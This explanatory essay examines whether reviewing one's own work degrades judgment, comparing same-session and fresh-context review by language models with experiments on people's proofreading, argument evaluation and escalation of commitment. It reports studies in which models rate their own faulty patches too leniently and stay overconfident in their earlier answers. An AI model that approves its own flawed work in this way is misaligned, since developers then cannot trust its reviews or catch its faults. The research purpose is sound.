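# Why reviewing your own finished work can make judgment worse, for models and for people

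## The question and how it is measured

Self-review means checking work you made yourself. Students reread their essays, programmers look over their changes before sharing them, and people now ask language models to check their own work. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, tries a change, runs the tests and ends with a patch, the set of lines it changed. The developer then asks, in the same conversation, whether to merge the patch into the main program.

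The model that answers also wrote the patch, and it still reads the record of how it did so. The developer could instead have pasted the patch into a new conversation and asked the same question. Researchers want to know whether the two answers differ in quality, and by how much. They ask much the same about people who check their own proofs or essays. The work under review is called the artifact, which can also be an action such as sending an email. Its author is the person or model that produced it.

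### Contexts, turns and roles

A model's context is everything it can read when it answers: its instructions, the earlier messages and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to a "working memory", separate from the text used in training. But unlike a programmer, a model does not remember writing a patch an hour earlier. By default, the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. Writing a patch can therefore affect a later review only through the text the software resends.

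That text is organized as a list of messages, each with a role that labels its source. OpenAI (2025) lists the roles in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. Other companies often use a single system role for both kinds of standing instruction. User messages contain what the end user types, or data that the developer wants the model to have. Assistant messages contain the model's replies. Tool messages contain the output of programs that the model has called, such as test results. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, this output comes back inside a user message instead. A turn is one side's stretch of the exchange. An agent's turn can be long, since the model may call many tools in succession, reading each result, before it hands control back.

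Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, explains that the software turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually with special tokens to mark where each role begins. The model then continues the sequence. "Assistant" is therefore only a label, and OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers write assistant messages that the model never produced. Experimenters use this to present a stranger's patch as the model's own, or the model's own patch as a user's. Attribution means whatever the reviewer has learned about who wrote the artifact, either from an outright statement or from the layout of the conversation.

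In same-session review, the model that produced the work reviews it with the history of producing it still in context. In fresh-context review, a new session of the same model or a different model reviews the work without that history. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a fresh reviewer that gets only the changed lines and the criteria for judging them. The guide's reason for recommending a fresh context is that Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote", which is the claim that needs testing.

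Same-session review also varies from system to system. Many models write out private reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning may or may not survive into the next turn. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the open model Qwen-3 loses all reasoning from before the user's latest message, so when a developer asks "should I merge this?", it can't reread the reasoning that led to the patch. Older Claude models work similarly. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer ones can keep the reasoning in context if the developer's software sends it back unchanged. In long sessions, the software may also replace early messages with a summary. Experiments on same-session review can therefore differ in how much of the author's reasoning the reviewer could reread.

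### Three comparisons that look alike

Experimenters test self-review in three ways, and it is easy to take the result of one for the answer to another.

One way to measure the effect is to keep the reviewer the same and change whose work it reviews. For example, a teacher grades her own essay and a colleague's, or a model scores its own patch and another model's. This can reveal self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over another's, even in a fresh context. But the two pieces of work may differ in quality as well as authorship. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that a strong model that ranks its own patches above a weak model's may simply be right. The experimenter therefore needs an independent measure of quality before calling the preference a bias. Even a proven self-preference would be a poor reason to open a new session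 for the review, because the model would have the same preference there.

To measure how the conversation history affects a rating, the experimenter has to keep the model and the artifact the same and remove the history. Khullar and colleagues compare three layouts. In the baseline, the patch appears in a user message in a new context, and the model rates how correct it is. In the previous-turn layout, the patch is in an earlier assistant message, and the user's next message asks for the rating. In the same-turn layout, the model writes the patch and rates it within one reply. If the ratings of the same patch differ between layouts, the model's skill and its preference for its own style can't fully explain the difference, because both are present in every layout.

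But "the history" still combines several factors. In real work these include the model's explanations, the test output, the abandoned attempts and sheer length, most of which a short layout experiment leaves out. The wording of the request can also differ. Teaching slides from UT Austin contrast a same-context request, which asks the model whether it missed anything, with a fresh-context request, which asks only for actionable findings. Comparing those two prompts would test the instruction as well as the context. This experiment can't be done cleanly with people, because nobody can erase an author's memory of writing. Experimenters can only approximate it by imposing a delay or by disguising the author's work as someone else's.

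A manager deciding who reviews what will care most about how the author compares with a different reviewer on the same work. Because skill, knowledge, blind spots and context all change with the reviewer, the result shows which arrangement catches more faults but not why. Other slides from UT Austin distinguish two possible causes. The author's first diagnosis may anchor its re-check, meaning that an answer it has already seen influences its later judgment, and a fresh start deals with that. Alternatively, a whole family of models may share a blind spot, in which case only a different model helps. When a different model in a new session beats the author, either cause could be at work. Adding a fresh copy of the author as another reviewer would help separate them.

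### What the measures count

Suppose a batch of 100 patches contains 60 sound ones and 40 faulty ones. A reviewer with no stake in any of them approves 54 of the sound patches and 6 of the faulty ones.

Recall is the share of target items that the reviewer finds. If the task is to find sound patches, the reviewer found 54 out of 60, so recall is 90%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's approvals that were right. The reviewer approved 60 patches and 54 were sound, so precision is, by coincidence, also 90%. F1 combines recall and precision as twice their product divided by their sum, which pulls the result towards the lower of the two. False acceptance means approving a faulty artifact. The reviewer approved 6 of the 40 faulty patches, a false acceptance rate of 15%.

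Each of these figures can make a reviewer look better than it is. A reviewer that approved everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 75% without distinguishing sound patches from faulty ones. Precision also depends on the share of patches that are sound. The neutral reviewer approves 90% of sound patches and 15% of faulty ones. About 98% of its approvals would be right if 90 of the 100 patches were sound, but only 60% would be right if 20 were. Precision on a strong author's patches is therefore not comparable with precision on a weak author's.

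The meaning of recall and precision also depends on what a study counts as a find. Research on bug-finding usually counts faults, so recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reported, and precision is the share of its reports that were real. By that count, the neutral reviewer, which rejected 34 of the 40 faulty patches, has a recall of 85%.

The remaining two measures, calibration and AUROC, apply to reviewers that give scores. Calibration measures how well the scores match actual outcomes. Of all the patches to which a reviewer gives an 80% chance of being sound, about 80% should turn out sound. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank sound patches above faulty ones. The curve plots the share of sound patches approved against the share of faulty ones approved, for every possible pass mark. Google explains the area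 more intuitively as the chance that a randomly chosen sound patch has a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer gets 1 and a coin flip gets 0.5.

A reviewer can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If 60% of the patches in a batch are sound, a reviewer that gives every patch a 60% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.5. Researchers don't always distinguish the two terms. In an appendix, Khullar and colleagues use "calibration" for the gap between a model's average rating of failing patches and its average rating of passing ones, which is closer to what AUROC measures.

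### Leniency and lost discrimination

An author who approves too much may be showing either leniency, which is a general shift towards favourable ratings, or loss of discrimination, which means that the ratings separate good work from bad less well than before. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe these as a change in response bias and a loss of sensitivity, and they consider separating the two to be signal detection theory's main contribution to psychology. In one of their examples, factory inspectors catch fewer faulty items as their work shift goes on. A stricter standard will help if the inspectors have only become more willing to pass items, but not if they have become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

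The 100 patches show the difference once they have scores. Suppose the neutral reviewer rates each patch from 0 to 10, approves anything at 7 or above, and gives these scores:

| Score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound patches | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| Faulty patches | 15 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Now let two authors review the same batch. One adds a point to every patch. The other adds a point to the faulty patches only, perhaps because the reasoning that produced each fault still looks convincing. Their approvals at different pass marks come out as follows:

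| Reviewer | Pass mark 7 | Pass mark 8 | Pass mark 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54 sound, 6 faulty | 44 sound, 3 faulty | 30 sound, 1 faulty |
| Adds a point to every patch | 58 sound, 16 faulty | 54 sound, 6 faulty | 44 sound, 3 faulty |
| Adds a point to faulty patches only | 54 sound, 16 faulty | 44 sound, 6 faulty | 30 sound, 3 faulty |

At the usual passing mark of 7, the two authors look almost equally bad. Approvals are right 78% of the time for the author who raises every score, and 77% of the time for the one who raises only the scores of faulty patches. Moving the passing mark to 8 fully corrects for the first author's raised scores, and the same 54 sound and 6 faulty patches pass as before. Because the order of the patches never changed, this author's AUROC is still 0.92, the same as the neutral reviewer's.

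No pass mark does this for the author who raises only the faulty patches' scores. That author's AUROC falls to 0.84. Ten faulty patches now score 7, the same as ten sound ones, so a pass mark of 7 approves both groups and a mark of 8 rejects both. A mark of 9 brings the share of approvals that are correct back to 91%, but it rejects half of all the sound patches. For any given number of sound patches approved, this author approves more faulty ones than the neutral reviewer does. Changing the pass mark cannot reorder the patches, so only better information about which ones are faulty would fix this.

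Leniency is not always so easy to correct. When scores pile up at the top of the scale, they no longer rank the patches, and a reviewer that answers only "merge" or "don't merge" gives no scores, so there is no pass mark to raise. Average ratings don't show which problem an author has, because both raise the average. The average would also rise if the author knew the work well enough to raise the ratings of only the sound patches, which would be an improvement. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which patches are faulty, whether from tests, from planted faults or from what happened after the merge.

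### On-policy and off-policy tests

A test of a model reviewer is on-policy when the model judges output that it generated itself, and off-policy when the output came from another model, a person or a fixed collection. This is separate from attribution, and Khullar and colleagues vary the two independently. For example, a stranger's patch placed inside an assistant message is off-policy, although the layout implies that the model wrote it. Some cases are borderline, such as when an experimenter records a model's patch, drops the private reasoning behind it and replays the patch in a later conversation. The model did write the patch, but the context is not quite the same as when it wrote it.

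Off-policy tests are popular because one set of patches with known faults can be reused for every model, which makes the results comparable. An on-policy test needs new patches from each model, and someone has to check which ones work. The share of faulty patches also varies with the model's skill, which makes precision hard to compare. Recent Claude models do not accept a prefill (text the developer writes as the start of the model's reply), so an experimenter cannot insert a patch the model didn't write in the same turn as the rating. The experimenter can still insert one in an earlier assistant message.

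Off-policy testing, which has a model review patches it didn't write, assumes that the model judges its own output as it would anyone else's. There is evidence that models rate their own patches higher, and an off-policy test can miss this. A developer might choose a pass mark that works well in the test, then have the model review its own code, where the same mark lets more faults through. If the model raises the scores of all its own patches equally, the developer can correct the pass mark once someone notices. But if it mainly raises the scores of faulty patches, no change to the pass mark will fix the problem.

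## Reasons an author might judge worse, and reasons to judge better

Authors could approve faulty work for several reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason. A programmer who is reluctant to admit a mistake needs different help from one who doesn't know it is a mistake. Some proposed explanations come from psychology and others from how language models work. There is also a good case that authors should be better judges, because they know things about their work that nobody else does.

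### Explanations from psychology

Leon Festinger proposed one explanation in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Two beliefs are dissonant when one implies the opposite of the other, such as "I am a careful programmer" and "I have just written a serious bug". Festinger held that dissonance is unpleasant, so people reduce it by changing one of the beliefs, adding others that reconcile them, or avoiding information that would make it worse. Decisions also cause dissonance, because the chosen option has drawbacks and the rejected ones had advantages. A programmer who has committed to a design can therefore feel better by thinking more highly of it. This should raise an author's ratings of faulty work more than of sound work, which leaves little to explain away. If so, the ratings become worse at separating sound work from faulty work, and a stricter pass mark won't fix that.

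Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The true answer is 40,320. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little. These students anchored on their own unfinished work, but in another experiment a number from a wheel of fortune had a similar effect. A colleague who hears the author's verdict before reading a patch should therefore be anchored by it too. Anchoring can also be easier to correct than dissonance. If a first impression that "this works" moves every score halfway towards 9, the faulty patches' scores rise most, but the patches stay in the same order, and a higher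 pass mark can still separate the faulty ones from the sound ones.

Authors may also read what they meant instead of what is on the page. Readers partly predict the words ahead of them, and authors predict their own especially well because they know what each sentence is for. If the word "not" is missing, the author may supply it without noticing. This would hide places where the text departs from the author's plan, but not flaws in the plan itself.

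Finally, the misconception that caused an error can hide it from the author. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so code that looks for weekends should accept 5 or above. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted errors in a set of programs and documents, including a weekend check that accepted only 6 or above and so counted Saturdays as working days. An author who typed 6 by accident could catch this on a second reading, but one who believes that Saturday is day 6 will find the line correct, however honestly and carefully they check it.

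### Explanations for models

A model chooses each new token based on a context that includes its own earlier output. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false justification. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%. So the models often made claims they could identify as false, to fit the answer they had already given.

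Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this dependence by having models keep a running total over many turns. They rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The length of the history alone can't explain the drop, because the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Larger models were no less affected by these errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

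A reviewer that solves the problem again from scratch might avoid this effect in the same way. But reviewing differs from adding numbers because the reviewer has to read the work it is judging. Khullar and colleagues found that giving a model more room to reason did not consistently make it less lenient towards its own work.

A small model without reasoning can depend completely on earlier text. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long list of records and write a running count with each answer. Around the hundredth record, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When Serval stated the true count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps. Adding one to the last number is a sensible way to count, so this is evidence that the model relies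 on its earlier answers, not that it is reluctant to criticise them.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) use the term "context pollution" for the spread of errors and stylistic habits from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that plots data with one method, then later asks for a different method. The model introduces a bug by carrying over a setting that suited only the first method. It writes correct code when the earlier reply is removed.

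Training may also make a model a worse judge of its own work. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations, in which the assistant mostly responds to what others have written. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) suggest that this training rewards a model far more for responding to messages from users, tools and the system than for criticising its own thoughts. When asked to audit its reasoning, the model tends to work out the answer again without naming the step that was wrong. Chen and colleagues think it lacks "addressability", the ability to treat one of its own claims as a separate object it can reject. However, they counted only explicit rejections, so some of the failures they measured may be failures to report errors rather than to notice them.

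Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, also blames the training examples, but for a slightly different reason. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. Tsui counted words that often signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", in several public training sets. The median example had none in five ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. If this explanation is right, models trained on such reasoning should be better at correcting themselves. Experiments that present a model's error as someone else's suggest that training and message labels matter, though the effect is much smaller for natural errors than for planted ones.

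The last explanation is that models use long contexts poorly. Song cites research showing that models use the start and end of a long context better than the middle, and that their performance tends to fall as the input grows. Song estimates that a working session can easily exceed 50,000 tokens, while the finished work and a request to review it may need only 5,000. Serval's model also had to notice when a record repeated an earlier one. Its error rate on this task rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards, partly because repeats from far back could occur only late in the run. Spotting a contradiction with a decision made hundreds of steps earlier is a similar task for a reviewer. But a different model given the same long transcript could have this problem too, so it doesn't depend on authorship.

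### Counting the same evidence twice

Several of these explanations have the same effect: the reviewer takes its own earlier answer as evidence that the answer is right. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a reviewer who has studied the evidence is 70% sure of A. The reviewer then sees its own earlier answer, which was also A, and treats it as the word of an independent witness who is right 70% of the time. Such a witness would say A with probability 0.7 if A is right and 0.3 if B is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives a confidence in A of

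(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

The reviewer's confidence has risen from 70% to 84%, but it should still be 70%, because the earlier answer came from evidence the reviewer has already taken into account. Given that evidence, the earlier answer was just as likely to be A whether A or B is right, so it adds no information. If the reviewer counts the same answer twice more, its confidence rises to 93% and then 97%.

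*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why a model might make this mistake. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize. A model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the expert opens box 1, the model can be certain that the prize is there. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it interprets its own choice as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues write the mistaken inference as P(prize | choice) = 1 and the correct one as P(prize | do(choice)) = 1/2, where "do" marks a choice the model made itself rather than observed. Much of the text language models learn from was written by people who had reasons for what they wrote. A model may therefore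 treat its own guess as if someone better informed had written it.

Models become more confident when they can see their earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its earlier answer or replacing it with "xx". In some versions they also gave it advice, supposedly from another model. Across all versions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the answer was hidden, but was about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. The double counting described above can't explain all of this increase, because it adds at most 15 points if the reviewer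 assumes the "witness" is as accurate as the reviewer is confident.

When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden. Double counting also fails to explain this result, because another model's answer is closer to independent evidence than Gemma's own and so should have counted for more. The researchers conclude that Gemma tends to stay consistent with itself, which is closer to commitment than to a simple error in probability. That tendency has limits, since Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. An author model may therefore defend its work when asked for a rating, yet give way too easily when told the work is wrong.

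A past answer carries information when its author had evidence that the reviewer now lacks. Suppose a model read a long file and ran a slow test before concluding that a patch was safe, and its software later replaced that work with the one-line summary "patch is safe". The summary is useful evidence. A reviewer who starts at 50% and knows that such conclusions are right 70% of the time should move to 70%. If the reviewer then examines separate evidence that would also justify 70% on its own, the two together justify 84%. A second attempt at a problem is often only partly separate evidence, because its reasoning differs from the first attempt's but shares many of the same assumptions. In the boxes example, the mistake disappears if the model can see where the prize is before choosing, because its choice then adds nothing to what it knows.

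### What the author knows

In decision theory, free information cannot make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, because the reasoner can ignore whatever doesn't help. This is a reason to expect the author to judge better, since the author has the finished work and the history of making it, while a fresh reviewer may have only the work. If an author is otherwise as able as the reviewer but judges worse, the author must be misusing the extra information.

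The author knows things that can help in judging the work. One is its aim, which may not be clear from the work itself. A patch that stops a program from crashing may look correct to a stranger, but the author knows that the customer wanted the program to save the user's data first. The author also knows the constraints, and so won't report clumsy code as a fault when it is needed to support an old database. The author knows which options were discarded, too. A fresh reviewer may recommend a simpler fix that the author already tried and found would break another part of the program.

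An author's biggest advantage may be knowing which shortcuts they took. Suppose that 100 reports each contain one important statistic, and that in ten of them the author wrote it from memory, intending to check it later. A reviewer can't tell which ten from the text and has to check all 100, while the authors could point to the ten that need checking. Similarly, an agent may be able to report that it skipped a slow test or guessed what an ambiguous instruction meant, when the patch may not show either.

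Song describes the same knowledge as a handicap. A creator knows the reasoning behind an unusual claim and the context that makes a missing section seem acceptable, whereas a newcomer judges only the work itself. Both views can be right about the same fact. The old database may justify the clumsy code, or be an excuse the author has stopped questioning. Authors are likely to judge better when the fault is a poor fit with the work's purpose or a shortcut they remember taking, and newcomers when the work has to make sense without the author's explanation.

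A model has this knowledge only while the history remains in its context. If its software has dropped the reasoning behind a patch, the model may have no record that it guessed. It could then have an author's disadvantages, because the patch is still in its own message, without much of the advantage. The useful part of the history may also be short. Huang and colleagues compared models' replies with the full conversation in context to their replies with reduced versions of it. Deleting the whole history made the replies substantially worse, but replacing each earlier model reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping everything, or better. The study tested replies to follow-up requests, not reviews, but its results suggest that a newcomer could get much of the author's knowledge without the full transcript.

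### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different ways to improve a review. In the table below, hiding the earlier answer means removing the author's previous verdict but keeping the work. Only a model can have its context cleared. The last row shows what happens to the author's advantage.

| Explanation | Hide the earlier answer | Change its apparent author | Wait | Clear the context | Change the reviewer |
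|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance and commitment | Little help while the author remembers it | Helps if the author believes it | Little help while the author has a stake in the work | Helps | Helps |
| Anchoring | Helps | No change | Helps a person who forgets the answer | Helps | Helps if the newcomer has not seen the answer |
| Reading what one meant | No change | Little help | Helps a person who forgets the wording | Helps | Helps |
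| Misconception | No change | No change | No change | No change | Helps if the newcomer does not share it |
| Conditioning on earlier text | Helps in part | No change if the text stays | No change | Helps | Helps if the newcomer does not get the history |
| Training on roles | Little help while the work is in the model's own message | Helps if the message label changes | No change | Helps | Helps |
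| Long context | Little help | No change | No change | Helps | Helps if the newcomer gets a shorter context |
| Double counting | Helps | Does harm if the answer passes for an independent opinion | Helps a person who forgets the answer | Helps | Helps if the newcomer judges before seeing the answer |
| Author's knowledge | Small loss | No change | A person slowly loses it | Lost unless someone passes it on | Lost unless someone passes it on |

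A new reviewer can help under every explanation, so we learn little from their success about what was wrong with the author's judgment. Changing the apparent author is more informative because the explanations predict different results, but the method matters. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a patch barely changed its ratings, while placing the patch in the model's own earlier message could change them a lot, especially if the model had written it. Clearing the context helps with every problem except a misconception, which the model learned in training and a fresh copy would probably share.

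People differ from models most clearly in how waiting affects them, because a person's memory changes without any effort. After a week, a writer has forgotten the exact wording of a paragraph and has to read what is there. The first estimate has faded, and the writer may care less about defending the work or may have learned something in the meantime. Psychologists have long discussed incubation, the idea that a break from a problem can bring new insight.

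None of this happens to a model between messages. It does no work while it waits, its trained weights stay the same and the software resends the same history, so the model computes its reply just as it would have a second after finishing the work. The reply may vary because models usually choose their words with some randomness, but the delay doesn't affect that variation. Song therefore argues that a fresh session works by removing information, not by giving the model rest. A delay can help a model only if something else changes during it, for example if new test results arrive, the developer releases a new version or the software shortens the history.

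## Experiments on people judging their own work

Some experiments disguise people's own work as a stranger's, or make them wait before checking it. Others test whether people stick with a decision, or grow fonder of an object, because they chose it themselves, without asking them to find errors.

### Arguments disguised as someone else's

Suppose a shop sells apples, none of which are organic. What can you say for sure about the fruit in the shop? The valid answer is that some of it is not organic, but people often get puzzles like this wrong. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave five such puzzles to 237 people in the United States, recruited through a website for paid tasks. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle and explained their choice in writing.

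Straight afterwards, the participants saw all five puzzles again. Each time, they saw their earlier answer and a different one, with an argument for the different answer that supposedly came from another participant. They could then change their answer. On four of the puzzles, the earlier answer shown was really the participant's, and the experimenters had written the other argument. On the remaining puzzle, the experimenters attributed to the participant an answer he had not given, and presented his real answer and argument as someone else's. The substituted answer was the valid one if he had been wrong, and the most common mistake if he had been right. Psychologists call this method choice blindness, because people often fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their answer.

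When the experimenters explained the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The analysis covers only the other 108, who rejected their own argument 56% of the time. Those who had argued for an invalid answer rejected their argument more often (66%) than those who had argued for the valid one (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, measured how critical participants were of their arguments before seeing them presented as a stranger's. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. Later, they evaluated the same argument as if a stranger had written it. The 86 people in the analysis changed 24% of their valid intuitive answers and 20% of their invalid ones during the writing stage, so writing an argument didn't help them selectively drop bad answers. When they thought the arguments were a stranger's, they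 rejected 43% of the valid ones and 69% of the invalid ones. They had become both stricter and better at telling good arguments from bad. Practice doesn't explain the improvement, since a second look at the puzzle during the writing stage had brought none.

The share of people with the valid answer rose from 43% to 64%, but this overstates the benefit of disguising people's own arguments as a stranger's. The swap gave a valid answer to everyone who had been wrong, and they kept it if they rejected the supposed stranger's argument. If participants had rejected 58% of the arguments regardless of quality, about 51% would still have ended up with the valid answer, so roughly 8 of the 21 points came from the design of the experiment. Participants rejected 69% of the invalid arguments and 43% of the valid ones, which is better evidence that they had read more critically.

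The people who noticed the trick also tended to be the better reasoners. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the right answer noticed it, against 30% of those with a wrong one. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, suggests that some of the people who remained may not have paid much attention to the puzzles or to their own answers. Trouche and colleagues point out that only 40% of those who said they had noticed could identify the switched puzzle, so many of them may not have caught it. Excluding them all was therefore cautious, but the remaining half were still not typical. They failed to recognise an argument they had typed a few minutes earlier, so they are a poor guide to how a programmer would judge a patch after working on it for a week.

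Besides changing the author's name, the swap made participants believe they had given a different answer, so the supposed stranger was contradicting them. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement matters most. On their account, people examine an argument closely when they dislike its conclusion and skim it when they agree, whoever wrote it. A colleague who already believes a patch works would then review it almost as laxly as its author. To test this, the experiment would have needed another condition, in which people read their own argument under a stranger's name while still believing they agreed with it.

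Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a later test that varied only the source. Participants read equally strong arguments from people they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. Trust is not the same as authorship, but the result suggests that a name alone has little influence. Khullar and colleagues found something similar in models. Stating who wrote a patch barely changed the ratings the models gave it.

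### Proofreading one's own text

Many writers would say that typing errors are harder to spot in their own text than in someone else's, but familiarity alone does not seem to be the reason. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy and Begin (1984) found that people detected spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. They attributed this to more efficient reading, not to readers skipping over the look or meaning of the words. However, these readers knew the passages from reading them, not from writing them.

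Daneman and Stainton (1993) had students spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life, then planted errors in the essays, such as "student like" for "student life". After a 20-minute break, some students proofread their own essay, some proofread a stranger's, and a third group proofread a stranger's after reading a correct version of it three times. The third group found 7% more errors than the students who had never seen the stranger's essay before. The students who proofread their own essays knew the text best, but they found 20% fewer errors than the third group and also fewer than the students reading a stranger's essay for the first time.

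In a second experiment, writers waited two weeks before proofreading their own essays, and then did about as well as people proofreading a stranger's essay they had studied. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the trouble came from extreme familiarity with the text, not from having written it. Someone who has just finished a text knows it so well that a glance at a few words brings back the rest. Of the results here, this one best supports the common advice to put a draft away for a while, although it depends on comparing two separate experiments.

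An attempt at Michigan State University to repeat the first experiment got a result in the opposite direction. Sixty-three students typed a short essay and, about 20 minutes later, proofread either their own or another student's. The experimenters had corrected the students' own mistakes and planted 20 new ones in each essay. Students who proofread their own essay found 88.6% of the errors, and those who proofread another student's found 83.3%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Students reading their own essay did clearly better on errors that formed a different real word, such as "of" for "or". They found 89.4% of these, compared with 80.0% for the other group.

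The Michigan study also weakens part of Daneman and Stainton's explanation. Eye tracking showed that authors' eyes stopped an average of 661 times, compared with 777 for strangers, and made longer jumps between stops. The authors read their own essays less thoroughly, as the explanation predicts, but they didn't miss more errors. Both groups found most of the errors, which left little room for a large difference between them.

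Pilotti, Chodorow and Thornton (2005) compared writing a text with other ways of becoming familiar with it. Participants read a correct passage and then either typed it out word for word or wrote an essay based on its contents. Both activities made later proofreading faster, but only copying made it more accurate. In another experiment, people who judged whether sentences matched drawings later proofread more accurately, while people who made up their own sentences did not. These results suggest that writing a text doesn't improve proofreading accuracy as other kinds of familiarity do, but doesn't reduce it either.

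Pilotti and Chodorow (2009) then found a case in which authors have the advantage. A computer program replaced small grammatical words with other real words in a passage the participant had written and in one by somebody else. These errors tended to stand out more in the participant's own text. The researchers suggest that a substantial change of typescript can weaken this advantage by making the text look less familiar. The common advice to change the font before proofreading could therefore be wrong for checking what a co-author or an editing program has altered.

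In a simpler task, Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012) had 36 people search for a target letter while reading their own essay and another participant's. The participants missed fewer letters in their own essays. Searching for a letter differs from looking for mistakes, but the result is another sign that people can still see the details of their own writing.

Planting errors makes the comparison fair, because experimenters know exactly what there is to find and can put similar errors in every essay. But it leaves out mistakes that come from an author's misconceptions, such as the belief that a school is run by a "principle", and the Michigan experimenters corrected such mistakes before the test. We can therefore learn from these experiments whether authors read what they meant instead of what is on the page, but not how often they miss mistakes they believe are correct.

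### Standing by a decision

A review often ends in a decision about whether to carry on, and people may find it hard to abandon something they started. The best-known experiment on this is Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974), published as a journal article in 1976. Staw had 240 business students play an executive at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division should get $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then saw figures showing the chosen division doing either well or badly in the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

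Students who had picked a division themselves and then watched it do badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. This extra investment after bad news is called escalation of commitment.

The experiment suggests that responsibility for a failing decision makes people invest more in it. Students who had picked a struggling division gave it much more money than students who inherited the choice, although both groups saw the same poor figures, so the division's need for money doesn't explain the difference. A higher opinion of the division from the start probably doesn't explain it either, because students who picked a division should then have favoured it after good results too, and there the two groups differed little.

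Replications of the finding have been too mixed to support a precise figure. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed replication from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data.

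Staw's result suggests letting someone new decide whether to continue. Researchers tested this remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. They found no support for another common suggestion, making failure less risky for the person who made the first decision.

### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm ran the first free-choice experiment in 1956. He asked 225 female students to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two to take home, and then had them rate the appliances again. Ratings of the chosen appliance tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall, especially if the student had liked the two about equally. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread of alternatives. Dissonance theory predicts it, and for decades psychologists took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

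Chen and Risen (2010) showed that the gap would appear even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose a student gives a toaster and a radio 6 points each. Her ratings are rough, and she really likes one of them at 7 and the other at 5. She takes home the one she likes more, and this time rates both accurately. The chosen appliance has gone from 6 to 7 and the rejected one from 6 to 5, which is a spread of two points, although she feels exactly as she did before. Her choice has merely told the experimenter which of the two she preferred all along. If she picks the wrong appliance one time in five, the average spread is

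0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 points

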